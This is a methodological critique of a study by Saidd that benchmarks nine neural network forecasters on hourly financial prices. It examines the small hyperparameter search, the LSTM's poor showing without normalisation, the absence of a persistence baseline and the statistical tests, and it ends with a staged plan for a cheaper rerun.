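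The frozen settings fit the reading that all three classes tried the same five configurations. At the 4-hour horizon, the search selected the same DLinear configuration for every class, with a 21-hour smoothing window and a separate mapping for each input. DLinear's search space has 50 combinations, from 25 window lengths and two kinds of mapping. If each class had drawn five configurations independently, the one selected for a given class would have appeared in both other lists less than 1% of the time. The LSTM also has a single selected configuration across all classes at each horizon.

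DLinear's settings can be checked more closely. Optuna passes the seed to an ordinary random sampler, which draws its numbers from NumPy. With seed 42 the first number is 0.3745, which gives a window of 21 on a range from 3 to 51 in steps of 2. If the search code samples DLinear's settings in the order window, mapping, learning rate, batch size, the five trials have windows of 21, 5, 43, 23 and 25. The two frozen windows printed for DLinear are 21 and 43, and their mappings match those trials too. Two different combinations of window and mapping, picked at random from the 50 possible, would both be among the five trials about 0.8% of the time.

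This remains an inference because it depends on the order in which the code draws the settings. The trial logs would confirm or refute it, but Saidd says the public repository lacks both the logs and the full training source, although an appendix still lists them. If the inference is right, the match on 43, which would be the third trial, also means the sampler was still drawing at random after two trials.

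By the top-5% formula given earlier, if two architectures each get five random trials, there is a 35% chance that only one search finds a top-5% configuration. Normally this luck would differ between classes and partly average out over the 24 cases. But with a single list of five configurations per architecture, a poor list affects all 24.

The pruner may have reduced the budget further. From the third trial on, it could stop a trial after the fifth epoch, so some searches may contain only two complete trials.

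### How much of each search space five trials cover

The search spaces differ greatly in size. Autoformer has 320 combinations and PatchTST has 24, counting the discrete options as printed, including the two batch sizes but not the learning rate. But the frozen settings of six architectures include a dropout rate that their printed search spaces omit. The last two columns assume that these six searched the same five dropout values as Autoformer.

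| | Options as printed | Most that five trials can cover | Options with dropout added | Most that five trials can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 320 | 1.6% | 320 | 1.6% |
| ModernTCN | 200 | 2.5% | 200 | 2.5% |
| DLinear | 100 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| iTransformer | 72 | 7% | 360 | 1.4% |
| N-HiTS | 64 | 8% | 320 | 1.6% |
| LSTM | 48 | 10% | 240 | 2.1% |
| TimeXer | 32 | 16% | 160 | 3.1% |
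| PatchTST | 24 | 21% | 120 | 4.2% |
| TimesNet | 16 | 31% | 80 | 6.3% |

ModernTCN's figure treats its two dropout rates as separate settings. If one value sets both, it has 40 options.

With dropout included, the search spaces are much closer in size than they appear in print, though five trials still cover about four times as large a share of TimesNet's space as of Autoformer's. Coverage alone doesn't explain the ranking, since TimesNet has the smallest space and came seventh, while ModernTCN has one of the larger spaces and came first. The number of options is also only a rough guide to how hard a space is to search, because a large space full of good configurations is easy to search.

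Autoformer seems the architecture most likely to improve with a longer search, since it has a large search space and a poor score. Saidd points out that it looks for regular cycles, which hourly prices mostly lack, so the improvement may be small.

All nine architectures share one learning-rate range, from 0.0005 to 0.005. A network that needed a lower starting rate could not have one, although the final training halves the rate whenever validation error stops improving. The documentation also gives conflicting batch sizes, with 64 and 128 in the search space but 256 in the description of the trials. If the trials ran at 256, the final runs used a batch size that the search had never tested.

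### The author's case for a small budget

Saidd says the choice of five trials was deliberate. Financial data are noisy and change over time, so a long search may pick a configuration that suits only one market period. The search ranges came from settings common in the literature, and the networks have roughly similar numbers of weights, except for DLinear, which is much smaller. The rankings also barely change between horizons, which Saidd takes as a sign that more trials would be unlikely to alter the conclusions.

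Long searches overtune more often, which is a reason to avoid hundreds of trials on a small validation set, but it doesn't show that five are enough. Sensible search ranges help more, because a random draw from a narrow, well-chosen space is rarely terrible.

The argument from stable rankings is weaker. Saidd compared the order of the nine networks at 4 and 24 hours and found a positive correlation on all 12 assets, from 0.68 to 1.00. But if both horizons drew on the same five configurations, an architecture with a poor set would do badly at both, which would also make the rankings agree. The agreement doesn't show whether more trials would have found better configurations.

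Saidd lists the search budget first among the stated limitations and accepts that it may disadvantage models with larger search spaces. Saidd expects that a larger budget might reorder the middle of the table but leave the top in place. That is plausible for the 12% gap between ModernTCN and DLinear on indices, but less plausible for the gaps to iTransformer and TimeXer, which run from 1% to 7%. In the TSLib benchmark, a hyperparameter search for each model cut iTransformer's error by 7% and PatchTST's by 18%, though on other kinds of data.

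### The LSTM: a weak design or a broken setup?

The LSTM came last overall, and Saidd concludes that recurrent networks are not competitive for this kind of forecasting. But the LSTM's errors vary widely between assets. On Bitcoin at 4 hours, its error was 8,030 dollars, 11 times ModernTCN's 732. On the euro against the dollar, its error was only about 18% above ModernTCN's, and it ranked seventh at both horizons, ahead of Autoformer and TimesNet. The paper lists the same LSTM settings for all three asset classes, so the difference must come mainly from the data.

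The most likely cause is the price level. Bitcoin and the Dow Jones trended over the period, while the euro stayed in a narrow range. The preprocessing scales every price by the average and spread of the training portion, so a later price above that portion's maximum becomes a larger input than any the network saw in training. The values in an LSTM's running summary lie between −1 and 1 and barely respond to larger inputs once they are near those limits. Its forecasts would then stay close to the old price range even as the market left it.

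Two patterns in the results support this. If a forecast is stuck at the wrong level, its errors are all of similar size, so the average absolute error is close to the RMSE. The ratio of average absolute error to RMSE is 0.98 for the LSTM on currencies and 0.95 on indices, against about 0.68 for ModernTCN on both. The error should also grow little with the horizon, since the forecast is about as wrong after 4 hours as after 24. From 4 to 24 hours, the LSTM's error grew by 36% on Bitcoin and 34% on the Dow Jones, compared with 103% on the euro, where the model worked.

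ModernTCN and PatchTST avoid the problem with reversible instance normalisation (RevIN). RevIN subtracts each input window's average, divides by the window's spread, and reverses both operations on the forecast, so the network only has to predict movement relative to recent prices. ModernTCN's search could switch RevIN on or off, and every printed frozen ModernTCN configuration has it on. The LSTM's search didn't include RevIN as an option, so more trials could not have found it.

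Saidd gives two possible explanations for the LSTM's result. Training may have failed to converge, in which case the score would be uninformative about the design, or a fixed-size summary may be unable to hold enough of the past, which would be a real weakness of the design. The training logs could help to separate these from the price-level explanation. A network that failed to converge has a high error on its own training data, whereas one that forecasts at the wrong price level has a low training error and a high test error. Until someone checks, the LSTM's last place applies only to an LSTM without per-window normalisation.

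### The missing no-change forecast

The simplest price forecast, called a persistence forecast, repeats the latest price for every future hour. It needs no training and is hard to beat. Saidd compares the networks only with one another, so the study does not establish whether any of them is better than a persistence forecast.

The published numbers give a hint. Suppose hourly price changes are independent with standard deviation σ, as in a random walk. The persistence error after *j* hours then has variance *j*σ², and the average of this over all hours up to a horizon *h* is σ²(*h* + 1)/2. So

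RMSE of persistence = σ √((*h* + 1)/2)

This gives 1.58σ at 4 hours and 3.54σ at 24 hours, a rise of 124%. Here is how much the errors in the study rose between the two horizons:

| | Bitcoin | Euro/dollar | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence on a random walk | 124% | 124% | 124% |
| ModernTCN | 121% | 121% | 122% |
| PatchTST | 122% | 125% | 123% |
| iTransformer | 122% | 121% | 124% |
| DLinear | 113% | 119% | 130% |
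| TimesNet | 132% | 110% | 169% |
| N-HiTS | 85% | 107% | 60% |

The three best networks' error grows with the horizon almost exactly as much as that of persistence, a forecast that repeats the last price. This doesn't prove that the networks repeat the last price, because a network that beat persistence by the same percentage at both horizons would show the same growth. But it fits with the directional accuracy, the share of hourly moves whose direction a network got right. This averaged 50.08% and ranged from 49.6% to 50.9% across all 54 combinations of network, class and horizon, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

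Saidd reports the 50% result but does not treat it as a test of whether markets are efficient, because a network trained to minimise squared error should learn to predict roughly no change if price changes are unpredictable. The ranking may therefore mostly measure how closely each architecture can learn to copy its latest input, with ModernTCN and PatchTST the best at it. The 60–70% penalty that Saidd attaches to choosing Autoformer over ModernTCN would then come from failing to match the rule of copying the latest input, which needs no training.

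Other researchers have included simple methods. *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), from the Office of Financial Research, a US government body, describes a benchmark that runs about a dozen methods, from classical statistics to recent deep networks, on identical data from seven asset classes. The working paper behind it, *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), plots forecasts from two classical methods, ARIMA and Theta, and two neural ones. On a series for bank cash, all four stay close to the true values. On the gap between Treasury bond prices and their futures, they differ widely from one another and from the true values. Forecasters cannot tell in advance which kind of series a benchmark contains, so they have good reason to include simple methods every time.

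### Which conclusions stand

The results support a fairly strong statement about the frozen networks. On these test periods, ModernTCN and PatchTST had lower errors than the other seven in most cases, and the training seed hardly mattered. Tuning probably could not fully close the large gaps to Autoformer and TimesNet, although a no-change forecast might well beat both. The absence of directional skill is also solid, because it holds for all nine networks in every class. So is the finding that more weights do not bring lower errors, since DLinear, with about 1,000 weights, ranked ahead of Autoformer, with about 438,000.

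Saidd's rank tests over the 24 cases find 33 of the 36 pairs of networks significantly different, including ModernTCN and PatchTST, where ModernTCN leads. But the 24 cases are far from independent. Each asset appears twice, cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, and the four assets of a class share a frozen configuration. Within a single class, no pair reached significance, which Saidd correctly attributes to having only eight cases. The smallest p-value a test on eight cases can give is 0.0078, but the Holm correction requires 0.0014 or less.

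A second test compares the errors of two forecasts over the same test hours. At the 24-hour horizon, the difference between ModernTCN and PatchTST is highly significant for the euro (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴) but not for Bitcoin (p = 0.45). The euro result compares only two particular trained networks, so it does not show that another hyperparameter search would produce the same gap. With average differences of 0.07% to 0.9%, it is safer to treat the models as tied.

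The order of iTransformer, TimeXer, DLinear and N-HiTS is also unsettled, as Saidd partly concedes. The conclusion about recurrent networks should be withdrawn until someone tests an LSTM with normalisation. ModernTCN should be compared with a persistence forecast, on more than one period of history, before it is recommended as a default for financial forecasting. For cryptocurrencies, which trade around the clock, the 4,500 test windows cover about six months.

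### The cheapest rerun that would settle the rest

Most of the open questions need little computing. The work can go in stages, and an early answer may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **No training.** Publish the 270 trial logs, which would show whether the searches repeated five configurations. Score the persistence forecast on the 24 existing test sets. If no network beats it by a clear margin, the order among the leaders has little practical meaning and the rerun can stop here.
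2. **Nine runs.** Add RevIN to the frozen LSTM and train it at the 4-hour horizon on Bitcoin, the euro and the Dow Jones, with three seeds each. If the Bitcoin error falls from 8,030 to somewhere near 750, the LSTM's last place came from the missing normalisation.
3. **432 runs.** Repeat the five-trial search for ModernTCN, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer under four new sampler seeds, at the 4-hour horizon only. Each seed takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 trials and, with one training seed, 4 × 12 = 48 final runs.
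4. **48 runs.** Pool the original five configurations with the 20 new ones, pick the best of the 25 for each architecture and class, and train it on all 12 assets.

The third stage needs only one horizon because the rankings at 4 and 24 hours were so similar, and only one training seed because training seeds added so little variation. Together with the original search, this stage gives five searches per architecture. If ModernTCN beats PatchTST after all five, its lead is due to the architecture at that budget. If the order flips between sampler seeds, the two are tied. The fourth stage tests Saidd's prediction that a larger budget would not change the top of the rankings.

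The total is 489 runs, a little over half of the original 918. The old test sets were already used for the published ranking, so the final scores should come from new data. The study's price series end in February 2026, so prices from later months can serve as a test set that influenced none of the choices.
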